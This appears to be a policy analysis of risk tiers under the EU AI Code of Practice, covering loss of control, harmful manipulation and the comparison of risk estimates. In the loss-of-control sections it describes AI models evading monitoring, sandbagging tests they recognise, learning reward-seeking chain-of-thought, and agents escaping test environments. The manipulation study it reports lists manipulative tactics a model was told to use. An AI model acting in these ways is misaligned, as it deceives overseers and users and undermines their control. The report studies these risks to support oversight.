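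A provider could also test the parts of the risk separately. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does this for strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Separate tests prevent a weakness in one skill from hiding strength in another, but someone still has to decide how dangerous a given combination is. There is no settled method yet. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment among the subjects that need more research.

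### Why AI research counts as loss of control

The Code includes the ability to automate AI research because it could lead to loss of control, for example if AI systems developed their successors faster than people could check the work. However, a company can also automate AI research and remain fully in charge of it.

Google DeepMind worries about misuse here as well. Someone who stole a model that could automate research, and had enough computing power, might quickly develop something much more dangerous. The company therefore recommends its highest level of security for this capability, above the levels for CBRN and cyber offence. Anthropic has also restricted outside use. According to the system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 has safeguards related to the development of frontier language models.

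Google DeepMind's acceleration level and Anthropic's threshold both describe an effect on AI progress, which fits Measure 4.1 poorly. The same model might double the rate of progress at a company with plenty of computing power and barely change it at one with less. Testers also can't check the effect before release, because it can't be observed until people have used the model for some time. Google DeepMind's automation level fits the Code better because it describes what the model can do.

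Even the word "double" caused confusion. Anthropic had to clarify in April 2026 that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The two can differ a lot. If researchers write code twice as fast but wait just as long for computers to run their experiments, progress won't double.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

By their providers' accounts, the models discussed below had not automated AI research, but the evidence for this has become more subjective.

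In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was the threshold in its policy at the time. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

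The people surveyed probably knew the model's weaknesses better than any outsider. But there were only 16 of them, so each answer moves the result by about 6 percentage points, and they all worked for Anthropic, whose model they were judging. The company also relied heavily on the result. According to METR, it argued that because the model couldn't easily replace Anthropic's most junior researchers, the overall risk from automating any kind of research was very low.

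Later Anthropic models were tested on how well they could substitute for the company's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, an unreleased system. These scores can show that one model is better than another, but they don't translate into a rate of AI progress.

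Zvi suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 back because it specialises in internal tasks, or because it is too capable or dangerous to release. The Code may not require a full assessment until a model is about to go on the market, but a model that does AI research could cause loss of control while used only internally. OpenAI applies its process to internal use "in some cases" where a model might circumvent oversight, and Google DeepMind covers internal uses that it considers high-risk.

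Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings would keep the model below both of the company's research levels. They do not bear directly on the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which the report assesses separately.

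OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which suggests that the model can carry out long and difficult work by itself. Astra probably has the skill at ordinary tasks that Tier 2 for loss of control requires. Whether it belongs in that tier would then depend on whether it can reliably avoid detection.

Park's *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that the traces of Astra's internal reasoning are significantly less legible than those of its predecessor, which suggests that Astra is harder to monitor. If so, it could move towards Tier 3 without becoming any better at deception, because Tier 3 depends on what monitors can detect. Better monitoring could also take a model out of Tier 3 even if its abilities stayed the same.

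### How far inability can support the case

The best argument for capability tiers is that a model can't escape human direction if it lacks the skills to do so. To undermine control in secret, it would need to understand its situation and conceal what it was doing. If tests show that it can't do one of these things, the provider doesn't need to know anything about its tendencies, which are much harder to measure than capabilities. Google DeepMind relies on this reasoning when it treats the risk from a model below all its capability levels as acceptable.

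The argument is persuasive for weak models, but it covers only secret loss of control. People might see that a model was misbehaving and still be slow to stop it, because it was acting faster than they could respond or because they had come to depend on it. In summer 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments, and the Code's definition doesn't depend on whether such behaviour is hidden. The Code's risk sources also include a simple lack of reliability, which requires no skill from the model.

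A model's situation can also change after testing. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that never stops has more time to act unobserved, even if the underlying model is the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* studies a related problem, "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. A provider that relies on a model's inability to cause harm needs a safety margin for such changes.

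The argument also weakens as a model gets closer to the tier. A low score on a test of ability shows that a model lacks the skill only if the model was doing its best. That is a safe enough assumption for a model that can't tell a test from ordinary use, but a model that can may have held back. This problem affects every risk with capability tiers, and Google DeepMind examines evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance even in its CBRN assessment of Gemini 4 Argon.

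### What a provider can rely on above the tier

Once a model has the skills to undermine control, the provider has to argue that the model is very unlikely to use them, or that safeguards would stop it if it did.

At its tracked level, Google DeepMind explicitly allows the risk to be judged acceptable on propensity alone, if the company considers the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. At the research levels, propensities are only one consideration. The company also has to show that its safeguards have made the risk of severe harm acceptable, and supplement this with a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to use).

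It takes a very large number of tests to establish that a behaviour is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 realistic tests and the model never misbehaves. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

The provider can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people give the model 100 million tasks a day, the test results are consistent with as many as 30,000 failures a day. (These numbers are invented.) Most of the failures might be trivial, and safeguards might catch the rest, but the tests alone can't show that. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

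Training can change a model's tendencies by accident. Webull, an investment platform, describes two such problems from Anthropic's August 2026 report. A bug in the training data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it should only have learned to flag, though Anthropic caught and fixed this during training. In at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model's chain of thought (the text where it works through a problem) leaked into the calculation of its reward. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns a high reward instead of reasoning that shows how it reached its answer. That would make its chain of thought less useful as evidence of its tendencies. Anthropic aims to reduce the leakage to below 0.1%.

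The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires providers to describe the limitations of their safeguards in the Model Report. It gives the example that training a model on instances of bad behaviour, even to correct it, can make later instances harder to identify. The model could then score better on behavioural tests without having improved as much as the score suggests.

Safeguards avoid some of these problems, because a provider can design them on the assumption that the model will misbehave. They include monitoring the model's work, limiting the tools it can use, and protecting its parameters against theft, including by the model itself. But by definition, monitoring can't reliably catch a model in OpenAI's Tier 3. A provider with such a model would need to restrict what the model can do, or have unusually good evidence about its tendencies. Classifying a model in this tier therefore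 identifies a safeguard the provider can no longer rely on, which is more useful than a general statement that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's earlier policy required an explicit case against the most immediate risks from misalignment once a model could automate entry-level research. As it became harder to rule out that models had reached this threshold, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response to uncertain tests, because an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missing one. It also means that the threshold had less effect on what the company did.

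Google DeepMind requires its safeguards to make the risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Measure 4.2 of the Code is stricter because it allows a provider to continue developing a model only if the provider finds the risks acceptable. If a model passed the tracked level during training, Google DeepMind's published framework would let training continue before the company had assessed the remaining risk, though the company would still have to judge its security adequate. To satisfy the Code, the company would need another reason to consider the risk acceptable in the meantime.

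## Tiers for harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial online copy by one of the Code's vice-chairs). The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

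The choice of targets excludes much of what is ordinarily called manipulation. The Code probably doesn't cover a swindler who uses a model to talk one pensioner out of her savings. It could cover the same swindle aimed at a million pensioners, or a single conversation that misleads a finance minister.

### How manipulation differs from persuasion

What makes influence a "distortion" is less clear, since the Code lists persuasion as one of the means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person free to reject it. On this view, a model that frightens someone into a decision has wronged them even if the decision turns out well. The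 paper calls this process harm, and uses "outcome harm" for cases where the person changes a belief or an action and is worse off as a result.

A campaign can mislead people with true statements. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which AI's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it gave, not on how well it tailored its message to the listener. A model that told millions of voters only the facts favouring one side might sway many of them without using any tricks. The Code's wording doesn't make clear whether this is strategic distortion. Providers need to decide, because a test that only counts changed minds will include honest persuasion.

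### Harm without deaths or damages

OpenAI's examples of severe harm are measured in deaths and financial losses, so they fit harmful manipulation poorly. A campaign that persuades enough people in a few districts to stay home on polling day can change who governs a country without killing anyone or destroying property. The size of the effect may also remain in dispute permanently, because nobody can rerun the election without the campaign.

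Measure 3.4 of the Code requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of such harm, but they can use ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of expressing the harm in money. They still need some idea of what would make a case critical, and the definition gives little guidance beyond mentioning democratic processes, fundamental rights and exploitation based on protected characteristics.

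The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) criticises this wording as too vague and asks for concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, or forged election records. It also calls for a separate risk category for elections and civic discourse, as in the Digital Services Act. The group wrongly claims that the Code mentions democracy-related risks only under harmful manipulation; democratic processes are also among the Code's examples for the screening of other risks. Its complaint about vagueness still matters for tiers, because testers can't directly check whether a model "could undermine democratic processes", whereas they can check whether it produces a convincing call in a politician's voice.

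### OpenAI's missing tiers

OpenAI's May 2026 framework has three tiers each for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but only one paragraph and no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the field is new. It argues that safeguards around the model, such as monitoring after release, may deal with the risk better than testing the model beforehand.

OpenAI also describes harmful manipulation more narrowly than the Code does. It repeats the Code's definitions of CBRN and cyber offence almost word for word, but its description of manipulation leaves out beliefs, high-stakes decision-makers and personalised targeting. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring is most likely to work in these cases because a coordinated campaign can leave a pattern across many accounts, whereas a model that quietly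 misled one minister would leave much less evidence.

The case against OpenAI starts with Measure 4.1, which allows criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four, so tiers are required for manipulation even if they suit it poorly. OpenAI also writes that it currently estimates probability and severity for the other three risks, but the Code requires these estimates, along with model evaluations, for every identified risk. The newness of the field is a weak excuse, because in the chapter's introductory recitals, as Zacherl reproduces them, Signatories recognise the importance of precaution "particularly" where the science doesn't yet permit a complete assessment.

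OpenAI's best defence is that the public has seen only a summary of its Framework, and Measure 10.2 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. In the paragraph on manipulation, OpenAI warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but no tier appears there. The phrase may be a drafting slip, or it may refer to a tier in the full Framework. Any such tier is probably rudimentary, since OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach.

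OpenAI could also point to a recital in favor of alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But the provider has to demonstrate this, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could without estimating the risk. If the full Framework has no manipulation tier, OpenAI doesn't meet Measure 4.1 as written, whatever its reasons. It could still try to show that it complies with the AI Act in another way, because Article 55 doesn't mention tiers.

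METR, like OpenAI, has found this difficult. Its template puts a number on its cyber offence tiers, but for manipulation it notes that a provider should define a measurable tier and then leaves the space blank. It does suggest safeguards, such as not training the model to influence users' opinions covertly and working with social media companies that build on the model. The November 2025 version adds monitoring for large-scale political propaganda.

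### Google DeepMind's exploratory level

Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

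The wording doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as substantial, and the framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so testers have to settle both. The level also covers only people who interact with the model. Someone could use the model to write a million misleading posts and affect a large population without any of the readers talking to it. That falls within the Code's definition but apparently outside this level.

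Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for harmful manipulation as for its critical CBRN and cyber levels. It argues against anything more costly because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself. This is plausible for a gradual shift in public opinion, but less so for manipulation in the last week before an election, when there is little time to respond.

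Anthropic's tiers for this risk are in its compliance framework, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind has also published the most detailed attempt by a provider to measure this risk. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of three countries and three topics. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms.

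- **Public policy:** Participants considered a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition in the US or a single minimum wage in India.
- **Finance:** They divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one.
- **Health:** They chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation.

The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In the first, people read cards and didn't talk to an AI. In the second, they talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers didn't tell this model to manipulate people, and they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the third, the model had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The cards also favoured one side, so the study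 compared a one-sided chatbot with one-sided reading.

#### What the researchers measured

Efficacy meant success in changing participants' beliefs or actions. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the model's side moved further towards that side, and as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. Participants could then make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also commit money, by giving up part of a bonus to donate to a campaign group or try the supplement, or by staking it on their investment strategy. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.

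Propensity meant how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not they worked. Another AI model checked each response in the public policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

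#### What they found

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Both models beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | Both models beat the cards, and the one told to manipulate did best | The model not told to manipulate did worse than the cards |
| Flipped belief | Both models beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | Both models beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | The model told to manipulate beat both the cards and the other model |
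| Commitment in principle | Both models beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Commitment of money | No significant difference | Both models beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | No significant difference |

The model told to manipulate used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the model without that instruction. Yet on public policy, the only subject where the researchers counted tactics, it was no better than the other model at changing minds. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since conversations containing them were less likely to end in a changed belief. Conversations in which the model maligned others or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when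 people were already resisting.

Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries. Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less, but they were more willing to act on policy and health, which a test that measured only beliefs would have missed.

#### How much the results show

The experiment shows fairly convincingly that a one-sided conversation with a 2025 model can change what people think and do, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence about manipulation because no group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the benefit of a conversation over a set of cards may explain part of the effect. In finance, where the models did best, the researchers suggest that talking may have helped people engage with the technical details.

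The poor results for health may also be misleading. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, and the model's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging. The researchers measured beliefs straight after the conversation and then told participants the truth, so they couldn't see how long the changes would have lasted. King (2026) warns in the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

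### Turning the results into a tier

A provider could use this kind of experiment to define a measurable tier. For example, a model might reach the tier if, when told to manipulate, it flips the beliefs of at least 15 more people in every 100 than one-sided reading does, in two of three named subjects. (The numbers are invented.) This tier would describe a capability, as Measure 4.1 requires.

The tier should use a difference in percentage points, not the odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and the same ratio can describe very different effects. Suppose the cards flip 2% of people and a model flips 4%. The odds ratio is

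(0.04 / 0.96) ÷ (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 2.04

If the cards change the minds of 20% of people, a model with the same odds ratio changes the minds of about 34%. That is about 14 more people in every 100 than the cards do, compared with 2 more for the first model.

The provider would also need to test people in the EU. None of the three countries in the study is a member state, and the results differed too much between countries to assume they would hold in Poland or Portugal. As with the other risks, the provider should test a version of the model with few safeguards.

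A bigger obstacle is that an experiment with thousands of people is slow and expensive, while providers release new models every few months. For CBRN, they can start with cheap automated tests. For manipulation, the study found that the obvious equivalent, counting manipulative tactics, doesn't reliably predict success. Until someone finds a better substitute, a provider might run the full experiment only when a model is clearly more capable than the last one tested, and allow a wide safety margin between experiments.

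The hardest step is connecting the cut-off to severe harm. Someone who shifts an imaginary investment after five exchanges may not change their vote, and researchers can't ethically test whether a model could talk people into something that would hurt them. Any cut-off would therefore be partly a guess. A provider can reasonably call its tier provisional for this reason, as Google DeepMind does, but the uncertainty doesn't justify having no tier, since providers also rely on indirect evidence for biological weapons.

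### Does reach matter more than capability?

One objection to any such tier is that the harm depends more on how many people talk to a model than on how persuasive it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million voters discuss politics with one model and it changes the votes of 5 in every 100, or 50,000 votes. A less persuasive model that changes only 1 vote in 100 would change 500,000 if 50 million voters discussed politics with it. A tier based only on persuasiveness would wrongly rank the first model as more harmful.

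This objection is largely right for large populations. Akbulut and colleagues cite research that found that AI models were already more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade, and that making a model larger was not one of the main ways to make it more persuasive. If so, future models may gain more influence from additional users than from additional skill. But skill still matters, because someone running a campaign can create reach by opening thousands of accounts, and a more persuasive model makes each account more effective.

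The objection fails for high-stakes decision-makers. Capability matters far more than reach in their case, because a model needs only one conversation to mislead a central banker, and the banker is likely to be harder to fool than the average user.

The Code allows a tier to include other measures alongside capability, so a provider could set a lower capability bar for a model with 500 million users than for one with 5,000. Google DeepMind considers the scope of a release only after a model has reached its capability level. A mildly persuasive model with a billion users would stay below that level, so the company would treat its risk as acceptable without considering its reach.

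### Monitoring after release

The best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring is that the reach of manipulation can grow while the model stays the same. A provider that monitors how people use its model can detect real campaigns, including kinds that testers did not anticipate. For example, it can notice hundreds of accounts asking for the same political message in different voices and close those accounts.

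The Code already requires such monitoring for every systemic risk, in addition to tests before release. The AI Office seems to take the same view. At a meeting with Signatories on 17 July 2026, it explained how data on a model's use can support risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). CADE reports that such information can "complement" evaluations before release.

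Monitoring after release isn't enough, because Measure 4.2 requires the provider to find the risk acceptable before it puts the model on the market. The provider also sees what people ask for, but usually not what happens to the text afterwards or whether anyone believes it. If it publishes the model's parameters, it may see nothing. User complaints won't provide the missing information, since the Code places special emphasis on influence that people can't detect. A search for malicious customers would also miss a model that manipulates ordinary users without being asked to.

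A provider that relies on monitoring could make that monitoring much more convincing by releasing the model in stages, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. It could start with a limited number of users, specify in advance which signs of manipulation would stop the expansion, and switch off risky features such as voice imitation before elections. The provider would still need a tier to satisfy Measure 4.1, but it could check for harm among a limited group before releasing the model to everyone.

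## Whether results for different risks can be compared

A provider that has tested a model for all four specified risks has very different kinds of results. It may know how much the model helps novices with laboratory work, how many hacking tasks the model completes, how well it evades monitoring, and how many people change their minds after talking to it. Knowing which risk is largest would let the provider put most of its effort there.

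At first sight the Code makes this possible. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm for every identified systemic risk, and the provider must include these estimates in its Model Report. But the measure accepts almost any format. Samwald and colleagues allow a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or anything else that is adequate, in words or numbers, and they give three examples:

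- a single rating, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a pair of ratings, such as an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact;
- a pair of ranges, with a percentage for the probability and an amount in euros for the damage.

A provider can use a different format for each risk. It could rate CBRN risk "critical", call a major cyberattack "unlikely" but "high" in impact, and give loss of control a 1–2% chance of causing €1–3 billion of damage. Each estimate would fit the wording of the measure, but together they would not show which risk was largest.

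Tiers don't make results for different risks comparable, because the Code doesn't require a provider to be equally strict about each risk, or different providers to use the same tiers. A model in OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyber offence and Tier 2 for CBRN isn't necessarily more dangerous in cyber offence than in CBRN. Google DeepMind comes closer to a common measure, since its critical levels for CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation all refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but it doesn't define the phrase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10% for defining its thresholds in numbers, and listed "severe scale" among the terms the company needed to define more precisely.

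The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods. If researchers developed reliable ways to quantify cyber risk, a provider might no longer be able to justify a one-word rating. But the resulting number for cyber offence might still not be comparable with one for CBRN.

### Deaths against euros

Suppose that a provider does give numbers for two of its risks. (All the figures here are invented.) It estimates a 0.1% chance per year that its model contributes to a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, and a 5% chance per year that it contributes to a cyberattack that does €2 billion of damage. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm per year:

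CBRN: 0.001 × 10,000 deaths = 10 deaths

Cyber offence: 0.05 × €2 billion = €100 million

To compare these, someone has to decide how much money a death is worth.

| Value of one life | CBRN | Cyber offence | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | €30 million | €100 million | Cyber offence |
| €10 million | €100 million | €100 million | Equal |
| €12 million | €120 million | €100 million | CBRN |

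Governments use figures like this, for example to decide whether a safer road junction is worth the cost, but they don't all use the same one. Testing the model can't help anyone choose between €3 million and €12 million.

The ranking can depend just as much on the probabilities. There is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a figure such as 0.1%. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.3%, the expected number of deaths is between 3 and 30, and the value of a life at which the two risks are equal is between about €33 million (for 3 deaths) and €3.3 million (for 30). A value of €10 million falls within that range, so agreeing on it would not determine which risk ranks higher.

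Multiplying probability by severity is also only one way to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that it can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor. They argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which considers how bad the harm would be before how likely it is. Their paper covers the Act's rules for AI systems, but it starts from the definition of risk in Article 3(2), which the Code also refers to.

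In the example, a severity-first approach ranks the CBRN risk above the cyberattack at every value of a life in the table. Even at €3 million per life, 10,000 deaths come to €30 billion, 15 times the damage from the cyberattack. The cyberattack would be the more severe event only if a life were valued below €200,000. A provider that valued a life at €3 million could therefore rank either risk first, depending on how it combined the same two numbers.

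Gasiola and colleagues note that a provider must also choose which event a probability refers to, such as harm from one conversation or harm at any time during the year. If each conversation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of contributing to a serious attack, 100 million conversations a day add up to a chance of about 3.6% a year. If a provider gave one risk per conversation and another per year, comparing the two figures would be meaningless.

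Picking whichever method gives the most convenient answer has been called "risk hacking". For instance, a company might collect little data and then treat a harm it has never observed as having a probability of zero. One proposed remedy is to require estimates under several interpretations. The Code doesn't require this, although the Model Report must explain the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model.

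### Manipulation has no exchange rate

Suppose the provider also estimates a 2% chance per year that a campaign using its model changes the result of a national election. This risk would equal the cyber risk of €100 million if the harm were valued at €5 billion. It is hard to see how anyone could show that €5 billion was too high or too low. The cost of rerunning the election would be far too low an estimate, because it leaves out years of government by people the voters wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

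The Commission ran into this problem when it prepared the AI Act. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission concluded in its impact assessment that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. They don't think this rules out numbers altogether, because courts award damages for breaches of rights. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad.

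The €400 award compensated one person for losing control over some data, which has little to do with what a country loses when deception decides who governs it. A provider could still apply that amount to each voter the campaign misled. With 500,000 voters, the harm would be €200 million and the expected harm only €4 million a year, far below the cyber risk. For deaths, a provider can at least use a figure that governments already use for other decisions, but for elections it would have to make the value judgement itself.

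Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity without assigning them a monetary value, much as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. This would work fairly well for comparing manipulation harms with each other, since most people would agree that swinging a national election is worse than swinging a council seat. It works less well across different risks, because a ranking shows that one harm is worse than another but not by how much. That isn't enough to decide whether a severe but unlikely harm matters more than a moderate but likely one.

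### The line at 50 deaths or $1 billion

OpenAI's framework has one threshold that applies to every risk category. Under it, a risk is systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

The threshold comes from SB 53, a Californian law that the framework is also meant to comply with. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" with the same two numbers but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI presents its threshold as one example of severe harm, so it could still treat such an attack as severe.

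If the bill's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage are treated as equally bad, one death is as bad as $20 million of damage. According to a committee analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the line at 100 people with the same $1 billion, which would make one death as bad as $10 million of damage. Ignoring the difference between dollars and euros, the earlier version would make the two risks in the worked example equal, while the final one would make the CBRN risk twice as large.

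The legislators probably didn't intend any such comparison. Under the law, either number is enough to qualify, and people with serious injuries count towards the 50. Still, the change from 100 to 50 is a reminder that somebody chose these numbers rather than deriving them from a measurement of risk.

The line also leaves out half of what Measure 3.4 calls for, because it specifies which harms are severe but not how likely they may be. The law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and gives no percentage. Both attacks in the worked example are well past the line and would still be past it if each were a hundred times less likely. A provider can therefore use the line to decide which scenarios to study, but needs another rule to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

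The line suits manipulation poorly, since a stolen election may cause no deaths or property damage. The Californian law isn't meant to cover manipulation, because it applies only when the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's version of the line omits this list, so a false rumour that caused a bank run and $1 billion of losses might count. The manipulation cases that worry people most would not count unless OpenAI judged them severe on some other ground.

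### Counting questions, 2025

Another approach is to compare the evidence from tests, category by category, without estimating harm. In an early attempt, *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well the standard benchmarks of the time covered the Code's risks. They had an AI model label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities each question tested, after checking the model's labels against those of human experts on 597 questions. They then assigned the capabilities and propensities to the four risks.

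| Risk | Share of questions | Questions on the most directly relevant capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

The percentages overstate how thoroughly developers tested for manipulation in 2025. Only about 0.3% of all the questions tested whether a model could manipulate anyone. The percentage for manipulation is far higher than those for other risks because, as the right-hand column shows, Prandi and colleagues included questions about hallucination (making things up) and bias in that category. Many of the hallucination questions were ordinary exam questions that a model could simply get wrong.

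The study was a useful warning that a high score on a well-known benchmark shows little about the Code's risks. It is now mostly of historical interest because it left out the specialised and often confidential tests that developers were already using, and providers' reports in 2026 rely much more on tests designed for particular risks. The number of questions about a risk also doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

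### A dashboard with one score for everything, 2026

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public website that scores 18 models using 19 benchmarks sorted into the Code's four risk categories. A higher score means safer behaviour.

The researchers reword or reframe each question from the public benchmark in several ways and also place it in a realistic work setting, with a job description and background documents. The published version doesn't count towards the score, because a model may have seen it during training. The dashboard then shows either a model's average result or its worst result on each question, and this choice can greatly affect how models compare. Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average, at 72.3 and 72.4, but their worst-case scores are 49.3 and 35.8.

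The scores for whole companies combine the results in two steps. The figures on the dashboard show that each category score is the plain average of the benchmarks that count towards it, and that the overall score is the plain average of the four categories. For Anthropic, in the worst-case view:

(85.7 + 73.3 + 75.4 + 59.8) ÷ 4 ≈ 73.5

The four numbers are for CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Giving each category a quarter of the total is itself a judgement that all four matter equally. It also gives some benchmarks far more influence than others, because CBRN has two benchmarks, cyber offence three, manipulation eleven and loss of control one. A 20-point gain on the loss-of-control benchmark would raise Anthropic's overall score by 5 points, while the same gain on one manipulation benchmark would raise it by less than half a point.

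#### Do equal scores mean equal risk?

Google's models score 52.3 for cyber offence and 52.9 for loss of control, and the dashboard gives both a C. The cyber score comes from how the models respond to requests for help with hacking and online crime. The loss-of-control score comes from multiple-choice questions about whether a model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. Neither score includes an estimate of how much damage would follow, or how often, so the similar scores don't show that the two risks are about equal.

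Unequal scores are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's models do much better on CBRN (85.7) than on manipulation (59.8), but this doesn't show that manipulation is the larger risk. The manipulation benchmarks include naming a country's role models and noticing that a quotation has the wrong author, which are very different from changing the beliefs of a population. Rewording is also less reliable for manipulation. A human rater compared a sample of the altered questions with the originals and found that 67% of those for manipulation still tested the same harm, against 79% for CBRN.

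Even within one category, a score depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Google ranks first of the nine companies on one of the two CBRN benchmarks (97.2) and fifth on the other (24.6). Its CBRN score of 60.9 is halfway between two results so different that they seem to come from different models.

The biggest obstacle is that the scores don't show how capable a model is. Three of the five benchmarks that count for CBRN and cyber offence do judge how useful the model's answer is, but a model that refuses gets a good score however much it could have helped. Another checks only whether the model agrees to help, and gives it no tools to do the job. A weak model that cheerfully agrees to everything may be less dangerous than a brilliant one that refuses 95% of the time. Emmerson and colleagues deal with this by letting users adjust for capability:

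score = s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on a general index of capability, and *w* is a weight from 0 to 1 that the user sets with a slider. Suppose two models both have a safety score of 80, but one scores 70 for capability and the other 20. With the slider at 0, they tie at 80. With the slider in the middle, the more capable model drops to about 49 and the less capable one stays at 80. There is no correct position for the slider. A general index may also be a poor guide to skill in biology or hacking.

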